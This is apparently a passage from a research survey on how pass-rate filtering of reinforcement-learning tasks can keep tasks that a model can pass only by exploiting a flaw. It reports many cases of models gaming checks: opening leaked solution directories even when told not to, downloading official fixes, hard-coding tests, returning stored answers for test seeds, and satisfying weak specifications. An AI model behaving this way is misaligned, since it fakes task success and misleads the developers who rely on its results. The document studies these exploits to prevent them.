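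This suggests that leaked answers are more dangerous in a filtered pool than contradictory tests are. A leak can bring the hardest tasks into the band that the filter keeps, including ones the model can't solve legitimately. If a hard task has a contradictory test instead, the model is more likely to fail every time, and the filter drops the task.

### Whether exploitable tasks are passed more often

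The experiments above mostly rely on flaws that researchers introduced deliberately. Rajan looked at flaws already present in SWE-bench Verified, using public results from 134 submissions to the benchmark. On 28 of the 49 tasks sampled, an attacking model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. The submissions passed those 28 tasks 63.5 percent of the time on average, and the other 21 tasks 25.7 percent of the time. Comparing only tasks with the same human difficulty rating reduces the gap to 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 submissions show a gap in that direction.

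The count of 130 out of 134 is weaker evidence than it looks because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 28 hackable tasks happen to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly every submission will show the gap. To test this, Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of 28 tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings and calculated the gap for each. At most one set reached 28.6 points. The result was the same when the random sets also matched the hackable tasks on the size of the reference solution.

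Another comparison removed most of the effect. Any task that accepts an exploit can be passed, but some of the other tasks may be nearly impossible to pass by any route. The attacker found a passing patch, right or wrong, on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. The gap for those 32 tasks is 27.1 points, almost as large as the gap for the hackable tasks alone. When Rajan drew the random sets only from these 32 tasks, again matching for difficulty, about 9 percent of the sets had a gap at least as large as the hackable set's (p = 0.09).

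Repeating the attack gave a clearer result. Tasks that the attacker hacked in at least two of three runs have a gap of 30.9 points, and random sets of passable tasks reached a gap that large only 1.4 percent of the time. Rajan describes the remaining effect as real but modest. The effect also rests on very few tasks, since the attacker passed 39 tasks in at least one run and hacked all but four of them.

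The first version of the audit reported a gap of 14.1 points, but that result did not hold up. It compared 14 tasks flagged by a weaker attacker with the rest, and 123 of the 134 submissions passed the flagged tasks more often. However, 8 percent of random sets matched for difficulty show a gap at least that large. Three of the 14 tasks also turned out not to be hackable by that attacker, whose only passing "exploits" for them were the correct fix. Without those three tasks, the gap falls to 7.6 points, which a quarter of random sets reach.

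Other reasons for caution are that the tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve software projects and that the attacker saw the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which a model in training would not see. When Rajan withheld those lines, the attacker hacked only 14 tasks in the first run, and the gap was 5.9 points, which chance could easily produce.

If hackable tasks are more often passable, a filter that requires a pass will raise their share of the pool, even if no submission ever used an exploit. But most of these tasks also have an honest solution, so the gap in pass rates doesn't show that exploits produced the extra passes, and it is weak evidence about tasks that can only be passed with an exploit. The gap is also an average over many different systems, whereas a filter uses repeated rollouts from one model.

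### Counting exploit-only tasks in a real collection

The audit of Terminal-Bench 3 by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues comes closest to counting exploit-only tasks among tasks that people wrote in good faith. It covers 639 tasks and 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents. Besides the trials that invited agents to cheat, the records include two other kinds of control run:

- In 1,605 reference-solution runs, the author's own solution went through the verifier. A failure suggests that the task is broken.
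- In 1,309 empty-solution runs, the verifier received no work at all. A pass would expose the crudest kind of flaw.

The auditors sorted the 125 tasks with no ordinary pass by applying checks in a fixed order. They first set aside tasks whose reference solution failed, then those where infrastructure problems caused at least half of the ordinary failures, then the four with strong evidence of a working bypass. The remaining tasks whose recorded reference runs all passed became the 78 "certified-unsolved candidates".

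The auditors counted a bypass only if it left a file or other lasting trace that defeated the check when the verifier ran, and that they could identify without relying on the reward. A suspicious score or reading the verifier's files was not enough. The four cases are therefore fairly credible, but the count probably misses others. The standard for certification was looser, since 53 of the 78 candidates had only one reference run.

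According to the published counts, 79 of the 125 tasks had a passing reference run and working infrastructure, and excluding tasks with a known bypass left 78. So only one of the four exploit-only tasks had a recorded reference pass, which makes it solvable in principle but too hard for the agents tested. The other three had no recorded reference pass and may be impossible.

The main difficulty for the selection argument is the audit's definition of an "honest pass", which is any pass in an ordinary attempt, as opposed to a control run. An agent that nobody told to cheat can still use an exploit, and its pass then counts as honest. The group of 125 therefore excludes any exploit-only task that an ordinary agent has passed. Any exploit-only tasks that a filter would have kept are among the tasks with at least one ordinary pass, which the five-way split doesn't cover.

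### Leaked solutions

Leaks are a useful case because researchers have studied them both as deliberate traps and as accidents in a real training run.

For the traps, Roth and colleagues put a copy of the reference solution and the tests in a directory called "admin" in each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and recorded whether an agent opened them. With no warning, the five models opened them on 23 to 48 percent of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered the rate to between 12 and 25 percent for four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 48 to 60 percent. When the prompt explicitly forbade reading the directory, three models never read it, but GLM-5.2 did on 4.5 percent of tasks and Gemini on 16 percent. Each model made only one attempt at each task under each prompt, so these are also rates across tasks.

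In the runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of the attempt, so models may not always try honestly before falling back on an exploit. Some agents may just have been exploring the file system. But if others copied the answer before trying the problem, some solvable tasks may look as if they can be passed only with an exploit.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on several kinds of agent task at once. In one kind, CodeWorld, the model adds a feature to a software project and succeeds only if all the required tests pass. They found that models were recovering the finished code from copies accidentally left in the environment, such as in build directories, package archives and caches. In one early run, models did this in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld rollouts but 42.84 percent of the rewarded ones.

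These two percentages imply that a rollout that used a leak was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. They also imply that at most 29 percent of all CodeWorld rollouts earned a reward, because otherwise the rewarded rollouts that used a leak would outnumber all the rollouts that used one. The model used exploits in only one rollout in eight, but those rollouts supplied more than two-fifths of the successes it was learning from. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

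Their sampling method would also have favoured an exploit-only task if one was in the pool. It reserves most of its budget for tasks with at least one pass, and among those it gives the most weight to tasks with a pass rate of two in eight. If the model can't solve a task but finds a leaked solution a quarter of the time, that task would get the highest weight.

However, the leak figures are totals for a whole run and don't show how the leaks were spread over tasks. The model may have copied solutions to problems it could sometimes solve anyway. Measuring pass rates on the same tasks before and after removing the leaks would have shown how many tasks looked moderately difficult only because of them.

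### Which premises have support

Zhang and colleagues' results add to the support from Du and colleagues' figures for the premise that most tasks in a pool have pass rates near 0 or 1. Before training, Zhang and colleagues ran eight rollouts on each task in five batches, covering software repair, command-line work and CodeWorld. In each batch, between 14 and 27 percent of the valid tasks had mixed results, with some rollouts passing and others failing. Keeping only those tasks could multiply the share of exploit-only tasks by at most 3.7 to 7, depending on the batch.

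Models also pass tasks they can't solve legitimately. ImpossibleBench shows this for tasks built to be impossible, and Terminal-Bench 3 has four apparent examples that arose by accident, although ordinary agents never passed them. The share of such tasks in a typical training pool is unknown. The 42.84 percent from CodeWorld is a share of rewarded rollouts and can't be converted into a share of tasks.

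The premise that models use exploits at middling rates has the weakest support. Measured rates range from almost zero to 100 percent depending on the flaw, the prompt and the model, and nearly all are averages over many tasks. The Wordle experiment instead repeated the same task, and two of its five models used the exploit either in every run or in none.

Zhang and colleagues had eight rollouts per task, known leaks, and a way to recognise when a model had used one. They therefore had most of what they needed to count exploit-only tasks before and after filtering, but that count is missing.

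## How the reference model shapes what is kept

Even if Zhang and colleagues had published that count, it would have described only their model in their setup. A task's pass rate depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Changing any of these can also change the share of passes that come from exploits.

### The same tasks under different prompts and tools

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. The benchmark uses real bugs from public projects, so an agent with network access can often download the official fix. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, with or without network access and with either a default or a strict prompt. The default prompt didn't mention looking up solutions, while the strict one included an instruction to work only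 from the repository provided. The same three models then read the full logs and voted on whether the agent had found an existing solution and benefited from it.

With network access, the results were as follows (as percentages of all runs):

| Model | Passed, default prompt | Passed with a shortcut | Passed, strict prompt | Passed with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 35.7 | 73.4 | 2.9 |
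| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 63.9 | 75.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 5.7 |

The strict prompt lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's pass rate only from 0.88 to 0.75, but it raised ℓ, the legitimate part of that rate, from 0.24 to 0.72. Most of the model's shortcuts under the default prompt were therefore unnecessary, because it looked up fixes for bugs it could have repaired itself. Its legitimate pass rate under that prompt badly understated its ability.

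The reference model's prompt also affects which tasks the filter keeps. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 276 of the 300 tasks at least once in three runs with the default prompt and 238 with the strict one, so a one-sided filter with three attempts would have kept 38 more tasks under the default prompt. The difference is 26 tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 40 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These are net differences, and some may reflect chance or honest attempts that the strict prompt discouraged. Still, they suggest that a filter might keep roughly 9 to 13 percent of this benchmark's tasks only because the reference model can look up the answer.

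Whether such passes count as exploits depends on the task's requirements. The default prompt did not forbid downloading the fix, and a downloaded fix is correct. But a developer who wants to train a model to repair code would be rewarding it for searching for an existing fix.

Without network access, 15 to 26 percent of all runs under the default prompt still passed with the help of a shortcut. The judges counted code that a model wrote from memory of the official fix, which no sandbox can prevent. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, agents looked for existing solutions in more than half of all runs under the default prompt, but at most 7.7 percent of runs passed with the help of one. A model's habits determine how often it looks, while the environment largely determines whether it finds anything. (The judges were fallible. Human reviewers agreed with them on 82 percent of verdicts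 about whether a shortcut had succeeded.)

Agents also respond differently to the same defective tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with most of the tests visible and editable. On nine problems, the tests accept only one of several valid outputs or include cases that break the problem's own rules. Some of these problems are nearly impossible to pass honestly because the expected output is arbitrary. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test cases on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, no agent did so more than about 2 percent of the time. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three hard-coded far more often on these than on problems with sound tests. The defects are accidental flaws in a widely used benchmark.

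*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) associates reinforcement learning with substantially more exploits on identical tasks, so a filter may keep different tasks depending on whether the reference model has been through that training.

Du and colleagues screened their software-repair tasks with one model in one agent program, and the resulting pool also supported effective training in two other agent programs. This is good evidence that useful difficulty transfers between setups to some extent, but it doesn't show that exploit rates do.

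### Four possible outcomes

The reference model's behaviour matters in four main cases.

| Task | What the reference model does | Filter's decision | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-only | Uses the exploit on some attempts | Keeps it | The policy can earn reward by the exploit, and perhaps in no other way |
| Exploit-only | Never uses the exploit | Drops it | None |
| Solvable but exploitable | Sometimes solves it legitimately and never uses the exploit | Keeps it | The policy may find the exploit later |
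| Valid | Fails every attempt | Drops it | The policy loses a task it might have learned from |

If the reference model never uses exploits, its pass rate is zero on every task that can only be passed with an exploit, so the filter removes all of those tasks. This happens whether the model refuses to cheat or fails to notice the opportunity.

Models differ a lot in how often they search for a task's official fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, chose 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM because their rewards varied strongly between attempts, a rule much like a difficulty filter. Gui blocked the network, deleted all later commits from the repository's history, and gave each model three runs per task. Nearly all of the eight models under study searched for the official fix anyway. They typically started with the repository's history, then searched Git's internal storage, and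 finally scanned the whole file system. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, did none of this on 19 of the tasks. On the remaining task, a build failure, it inspected installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary work.

Since there was nothing to find, none of these attempts led to an exploit pass. But if the fixes had been there, a filter based on Opus would probably have dropped the tasks Opus couldn't solve, while a filter based on one of the other models might have kept them. The two tasks with no attempts had among the lowest reward variation of the 20. Gui didn't run the models on tasks the selection rule had rejected, so the study can't show whether the rule favoured tasks that lead to this behaviour.

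When the reference model solves an exploitable task legitimately, the filter keeps the task for a good reason, and reading the accepted rollouts reveals nothing wrong. Eight rollouts without an exploit are weak evidence that the model never uses one. If it used the exploit 31 percent of the time, eight clean rollouts would still occur about one time in twenty. The policy being trained may use the exploit at a different rate from the start. That rate can also change, and some exploits appear only during training. *DARE* (2026) found that common methods of estimating difficulty became less accurate as training went on.

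A filter that discards tasks the reference model always fails also discards valid ones, and would have discarded the 78 certified-unsolved candidates in Terminal-Bench 3. Developers generally accept this loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes dropping terminal tasks that a strong model failed in every attempt, but concedes that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. It notes that a sound task can look too hard if, for example, the agent can't reach a website or the time limit is too strict. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a partial remedy. After each pass through the data, its filter drops problems that the policy always or never solved, but returns each unsolved one with 10 percent probability in case the policy can now solve it. This can also bring back exploit-only tasks.

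Unless hard tasks are scarce, a reference model that misses exploits is better than one that finds them, even if it also solves somewhat fewer tasks. The filter may then drop some valid tasks, but losing that training data does less harm than keeping exploit-only tasks, which reward the wrong behaviour.

### What a stronger reference model changes

A stronger model usually solves more of the valid tasks, so the filter discards fewer of them. A stronger model can also find more exploits. Rajan measured this by varying the attacker on the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, again counting a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked once, with an excerpt from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked three times with the excerpt and three times without it.

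| Attacker | Hackable tasks in each run | Average share | Share with a difference on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference solution | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter, because a patch that differs from the reference only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. By either standard, the same tests appear far more exploitable when the attacker is stronger. The excerpt from the reference solution also helped the attacker a lot, partly by showing it what to avoid. Without the excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one, so an attacker trying to cheat can end up fixing the bug.

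A stronger reference model improves the filtered pool if the number of valid tasks it solves grows proportionally faster than the number of impossible tasks it exploits. In an invented example, a weak model solves 1,000 valid tasks and exploits 50 impossible ones, so exploit-only tasks make up 4.8 percent of what a one-sided filter keeps. A stronger model solves 1,500 valid tasks. If it exploits 130 impossible ones, the exploit-only share rises to 8 percent, but if it exploits only 60, the share falls to 3.8 percent.

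A further problem arises when the reference model is much stronger than the policy, as in Gandhi and colleagues' pipeline. The reference model may be able to solve a hard task that has a flawed verifier, while the policy can earn a reward only by exploiting the flaw. The filter then correctly classifies the task as possible and keeps it.

### Models told to cheat and models told to solve

Rajan's attackers had instructions to cheat, so their results show how many tasks permit an exploit. A reference model has instructions to solve the task, and will pass by an exploit only if it tries one and the attempt works. For rollouts that would otherwise fail, this can be written as

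g = t × w

where t is the chance that the model tries a shortcut and w is the chance that the shortcut passes. Greater ability should raise w, but it may lower t, because a capable model gets stuck less often and its training may discourage cheating.

Science questions provide some evidence for this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of model judges looked for solutions that used guessing, numerical search or a check of a remembered answer instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched.

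Such shortcuts produced 8.2 to 44.1 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. They were more common on harder problems, accounting for 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems and 37.4 percent of solutions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

Across models, t and w can move in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts in 60 percent of its solutions and GPT-5.5 in only 22 percent, but GPT-5.5's shortcuts reached the right answer about 46 percent of the time, against 7 percent for GPT-4.1. Applying g = e ÷ (1 − ℓ) to the published totals gives an average g of about 0.16 for GPT-5.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4.1. A filter would therefore have kept more guessable problems with GPT-5.5, the stronger model, as the reference model. Ability alone doesn't determine g, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.5 and its g is only 0.06.

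These values are rough because the judges missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that human experts identified and flagged 17 percent of the solutions that the experts considered clean. The values also depend on counting every shortcut as an exploit, which assumes that the questions ask for a derivation.

Ren and colleagues also tried prompts that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to give up. As the prompts became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. Ludwig and colleagues' strict prompt had a similar effect on coding agents. Both results suggest that measuring pass rates under a strict prompt would be an easy precaution, even if training will use an ordinary one. The filter should then keep fewer exploit-only tasks, though it should also drop some valid ones. The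 precaution doesn't help with tasks that the reference model can solve and the policy can exploit.

Attack results can also miss flaws that matter in ordinary use. Rajan attacked each of 112 DeepSWE tasks once and succeeded on 9. A separate check of 1,344 passing patches from leading models found 12 wrong ones on eight tasks. This check left out tasks that the audit had already fixed or excluded. An attacker looks for shortcuts, whereas a model trying to solve the task may submit an incomplete fix that weak tests accept. Both produce exploit passes, since neither patch does what the task requires.

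### What accepted rollouts contain

Some training sets consist entirely of rollouts that a verifier accepted, which makes it possible to check what a passing result was worth. SWE-smith, a collection of repair tasks with artificially inserted bugs, released 5,016 agent runs that served as training examples for a coding model. Its developers kept each run because the patch passed the task's tests, the same condition that a one-sided filter applies. Rajan checked these runs in three steps:

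1. Rajan set aside patches that matched the reference solution and took one of the remaining runs for each task in 12 repositories. This gave 873 patches with a usable result.
2. For each patch, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on several inputs. Rajan ran it on both the patch and the reference solution. On 169 patches (19.4 percent), the results differed for an input that the bug report describes.
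3. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 patches under fixed criteria. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless differences and 18 to be unclear.

The 60 wrong fixes are 6.9 percent of the patches checked. A second model, which did not see the first verdicts, flagged 56 of them and 32 others. This suggests a range from 6.4 percent, counting only patches flagged in both reviews, to 10.5 percent, counting those flagged in either. Some of the wrong fixes are blatant, such as a patch that recognises the random seeds used in the tests and returns answers from a stored table. Others are incomplete, such as one that loads only 400 of 589 components.

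The same procedure found wrong fixes in 5.4 percent of 485 runs from R2E-Gym, another public set. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found them in 2.3 percent of 384 runs. Because the reviews differed in strictness, these rates can't be used to rank the three sets. Models from a single family wrote the test programs and made every judgement, and no human checked their work. A short test program can also miss a difference. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples cover only some of the repositories.

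These audits give a rough upper limit on the share of exploit-only tasks. Every accepted run on an exploit-only task is an exploit pass. Because Rajan checked one accepted run per task, each exploit-only task in the sample should have contributed a wrong fix, so the share of such tasks can't exceed the share of wrong fixes. For SWE-smith this limit is about 7 to 10 percent if the reviews are right, or 19 percent if every difference on a described input counts as wrong. The true share is probably lower, because solvable tasks also produce incomplete fixes. The limit applies only to the models that produced the runs, and it holds only if the checks missed few wrong patches. It also doesn't cover exploits that produce correct code, such as copying a leaked fix.

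*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher rate of wrong passes. The study covered 4,487 passing runs by leading models on five coding benchmarks. For each run, one agent listed the task's requirements, wrote tests for those the patch seemed to violate, and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent then rejected tests that checked for anything the task didn't require. By this method, 34.4 percent of the passing runs violated a requirement.

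Rajan cites TestJack's rate of exploit passes on DeepSWE as 43.5 percent, but Rajan's own check found 0.9 percent. The two audits used different runs and different standards of proof. Yao and colleagues needed one valid failing test, which could concern a requirement that the task only implies. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews, and describes the result as a lower bound. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether implied requirements count as part of what a task asks. The verifier rewards solutions that miss an implied edge case as well as those that special-case a test, although these are different failures.

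### Whether several reference models help

A developer could run several reference models instead of one. How much this helps depends on how the filter combines them and whether they fail independently. Suppose a filter based on one model keeps 80 percent of valid tasks and 30 percent of exploit-only ones, and a filter based on a second, independent model has the same rates (again invented).

| Rule | Valid tasks kept | Exploit-only tasks kept |
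|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 30% |
| Both models must accept the task | 64% | 9% |
| Either model may accept the task | 96% | 51% |

Requiring the two models to agree removes most of the exploit-only tasks, along with a moderate share of the valid ones. Accepting a task if either model passes it increases the exploit-only share of the pool. If the two models use the same exploits on the same tasks, either rule keeps 30 percent of those tasks, the same as with one model.

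Models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models both erred at random on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports considerably more agreement than that, including 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which a developer would most want to use. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

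Questions with wrong reference answers pass the filter only when the reference model makes the same mistake. A second model trained on similar data may make that mistake too, so adding one may not remove these questions.

Exploits and oversights also overlap across runs and models. Yao and colleagues tested a version of their method that audits only a random sample of runs and reuses the resulting tests on all other runs of the same task. On three benchmarks, it recovered 72.4 percent of the wrong passes the full audit had found, because different runs often fail in the same way. The models in Gui's study also used similar sequences of commands when they searched for leaked fixes.

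Comparing models can reveal more about a question than counting their passes. The weak-and-strong comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* leads to a rule of discarding any question that the weak model passes more often than the strong one. The Beam report describes a similar rule for mathematics and science. Another of its checks has several independent solvers work out the answer again and accepts the question only if they agree.

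Item response theory, the branch of educational testing that includes the guessing parameter c, extends such comparisons to large numbers of models. Its four-parameter version gives the chance that a model with ability θ matches the reference answer as

c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The new parameter is the ceiling d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the reference answer. It should be near 1 for a valid question and low for a question whose reference answer is wrong.

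Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted this formula to the answers of 114 models on about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they tested whether a ceiling of 0 explained the answers better than a ceiling of 1, which would mean that stronger models gave the reference answer less often. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95 percent had wrong reference answers, according to labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' judgements. Errors that all strong models share could affect those labels too. Land and Bikel credit Rodriguez and colleagues with using the ceiling in 2021 to remove unsolvable questions.

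In the same study, one model built to score other models' answers agreed with 78 percent of the wrong reference answers, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have seen the questions in training or overfitted to the benchmarks. If used as a reference model, it would have let through most of the questions that a developer should discard.

A low ceiling does not prove that a task is impossible, because the question may be ambiguous or too hard for every model in the sample. The method also needs results from many models, which is practical for multiple-choice questions but takes a lot of compute for agent tasks that run for hours.

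Exploits are harder to detect this way than wrong reference answers. Stronger models increasingly reject a wrong answer, but they may use an exploit more often if it takes skill to find. Sonnet 5.5 hacked more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4, so the pass rate on an exploit-only task could rise with ability just as it does on a sound one. Comparing a weak model with a strong one has the same problem. The cross-domain paper's filter keeps science questions only if the strong model's pass rate is at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's. These methods would flag an exploit-only task if stronger models used the exploit less often. Gabor and colleagues found that the rate of reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but they warn that the hacking may just have moved to harder tasks.

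## Checks before training

Comparing models' pass rates doesn't reliably separate exploits from honest solutions, so developers need other evidence about each task. Several checks can provide it, and they detect different defects.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | A verifier that rejects the intended solution | Exploits on tasks that have an honest solution |
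| Run an empty solution | A verifier that accepts no work at all | Exploits that take any effort |
| Read the task and its verifier | Weak tests, leaked answers, contradictory instructions | Defects that appear only when the task runs |
| Judge the accepted rollouts | Exploits that the reference model used | Exploits that only the policy will use |
| Attack the task | Exploits that a determined model can find | Exploits beyond the attacker's ability |

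### Running solutions with a known result

The reference solution should pass the verifier, and an empty solution should fail. Testing this takes two verifier runs and no model calls, so there is little reason to skip it. The Terminal-Bench 3 audit and ImpossibleBench both used such runs.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes a task that a reference run would probably have exposed. The agent had to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers, and the verifier checked whether the two programs agreed. But the original program was broken and reported success on every comparison the agent tried, including whether version 1.9.0 is greater than 2.0.0. A correct replacement would therefore disagree with it on every false comparison. The agent noticed this, submitted a script that always reports success, and earned full reward. This looks like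 an accidental exploit-only task, which no honest solution can pass.

A reference solution may fail because of a missing package or a slow download, so a failed run doesn't prove that the verifier is wrong. Rajan excluded one of the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its reference patch failed in the test setup. The cause hardly matters for training, because if the reference solution fails consistently, a policy in the same setup probably can't earn a reward with a correct solution either.

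A successful run shows only that one correct solution passes. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found that at least 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks in the same benchmark have tests that reject correct solutions. When tests fit the reference solution too closely, it passes but other correct solutions fail. This lowers the legitimate pass rate, so exploits make up a larger share of the remaining passes.

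### Reading the verifier before measuring difficulty

RIVER, the training recipe in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, begins by auditing tasks without running them. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, verifier and environment files, and judged whether a competent agent that followed the instructions could understand the task and pass it. It gave each task one of eight labels. Of 14,399 environments from TMax, a public set of synthetic command-line tasks, it labelled 35.8 percent as clean and 40.4 percent as having a verifier that was too weak. In two other public sets, it labelled 10.1 and 3.3 percent as clean.

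Only the clean environments went through the difficulty filter. GPT-5.4 attempted each one twice, and the filter dropped those the model failed both times. About 3,500 remained, roughly two thirds of the clean environments.

Reversing the order would have left the same tasks, because each had to pass both steps. Auditing first saved compute, because reading a task takes much less compute than attempting it, and GPT-5.4 did not have to attempt the roughly 9,200 environments that the audit rejected. However, if GPT-5.4 had attempted all 14,399 environments, comparing the labels before and after the filter would have shown whether weak verifiers became more common. The paper reports no such comparison, and the literature leaves the question open.

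TMax would have been a good pool for this because its developers had not filtered it by pass rate. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tmax* that they deliberately skipped this filtering and relied on training to ignore tasks with uniform results. The 40.4 percent figure therefore applies to the pool before any selection by difficulty.

One of the leaks in TMax shows how a task can be exploit-only for a particular model. The agent had to recover scrolling text from a video. Its honest attempt had a similarity of 0.368 to the correct answer, but the verifier required 0.85. The agent then copied the answer from a readable reference file in the environment and earned full reward. A more capable model might have passed without the file.

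#### How far to trust the labels

The audit's rejections are more reliable than its approvals. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the environments again, 15 from each label, without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 94 of the 105 rejected environments were defective, but it found only 6 of the 15 labeled clean to be clean. If 6 in 15 held for all the environments labeled clean, both models would approve only about 14 percent of the pool, although 15 environments are too few for a precise estimate.

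A newer judge, GPT 5.6 Sol, was much stricter. When Ivison and colleagues had it apply the same labels to their original 14,601 tasks, it labeled 76.4 percent too weak and only 7.7 percent clean. The share of weak verifiers therefore depends heavily on the judge, and it doesn't measure how many tasks a model would exploit in practice. For example, one rejected task asks for a C program that uses specific system functions, while its verifier checks only the resulting files and the name of the running process. A solution in another language would pass, but a model might never try one.

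Defective tasks that the audit misses still go through the difficulty filter, which removes unpassable tasks but can keep exploitable ones. The audit therefore does not remove the selection effect, but it reduces the number of defective tasks affected.

#### Whether the audit improved training

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* tests the recipe by comparing training on the filtered set with training on 3,500 random TMax environments. The scores below are percentages on four benchmarks, averaged over three seeds.

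| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Random 3,500 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| RIVER's 3,500 | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |

The filtered set did better on average and on three of the four benchmarks. But the random set, most of which GPT-5.4 would have labelled defective, still produced three quarters of the filtered set's average gain (5.2 points against 6.9). The model therefore learned a lot that was useful despite the weak verifiers.

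The comparison can't show how much of the remaining 1.7 points came from better verifiers, because the filtered set also lacks the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, many of which would have wasted rollouts. RIVER also penalizes repeating nearly identical commands, and it's unclear from the paper whether the random run used this penalty. A fairer test would add a third set of the same size, filtered by GPT-5.4's attempts but not by the audit. If exploit-only tasks hurt training, a model trained on that set should score lower than one trained on the audited set.

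### When removing weak specifications lowers the reward

Stricter tasks can make training look much less successful. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task comes with a formal specification, which lists the conditions the program must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies them, but a proof is of little use if the specification is weak.

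The first run used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and tasks adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539. The reward gave some credit for programs that compiled but couldn't be verified, so the average isn't exactly a pass rate. Tan then read the outputs logged at each checkpoint for five held-out tasks. On one task, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, and the model returned zero. Another specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

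Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every task in a larger Dafny collection for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the problem, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 met the chosen standard. Only 29 percent of the APPS tasks did, the lowest share of the eight sources, so the first run had probably used an unusually easy pool to game. (Some of those tasks may have failed for being trivial.)

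Training on the filtered tasks gave very different rewards:

| Run | Final training reward | Best held-out reward | Final held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original APPS tasks | 0.752 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 0.090 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The drop can't all be attributed to the loss of exploits, because the filter also removed trivial tasks, the second run drew on seven additional sources, and the model had to give its answers in a new format. The second run also got worse after its best checkpoint, which a harder pool alone doesn't explain. A larger model, with up to four attempts and feedback from the verifier, later solved 31.1 percent of the filtered held-out tasks, so they were at least learnable.

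Tan's summary of the results gives each trained model's score only on held-out tasks from its own pool, so the effect on wider performance is unknown. The model with a reward of 0.097 may be better or worse at writing correct programs than the one with 0.539. Finding out would require testing both on the same set of sound tasks.

A developer should therefore expect the training reward to fall after a successful audit, and shouldn't use the reward to judge the audit. The lower reward is still a drawback because, as Tan points out, fewer groups of rollouts then contain both passes and failures.

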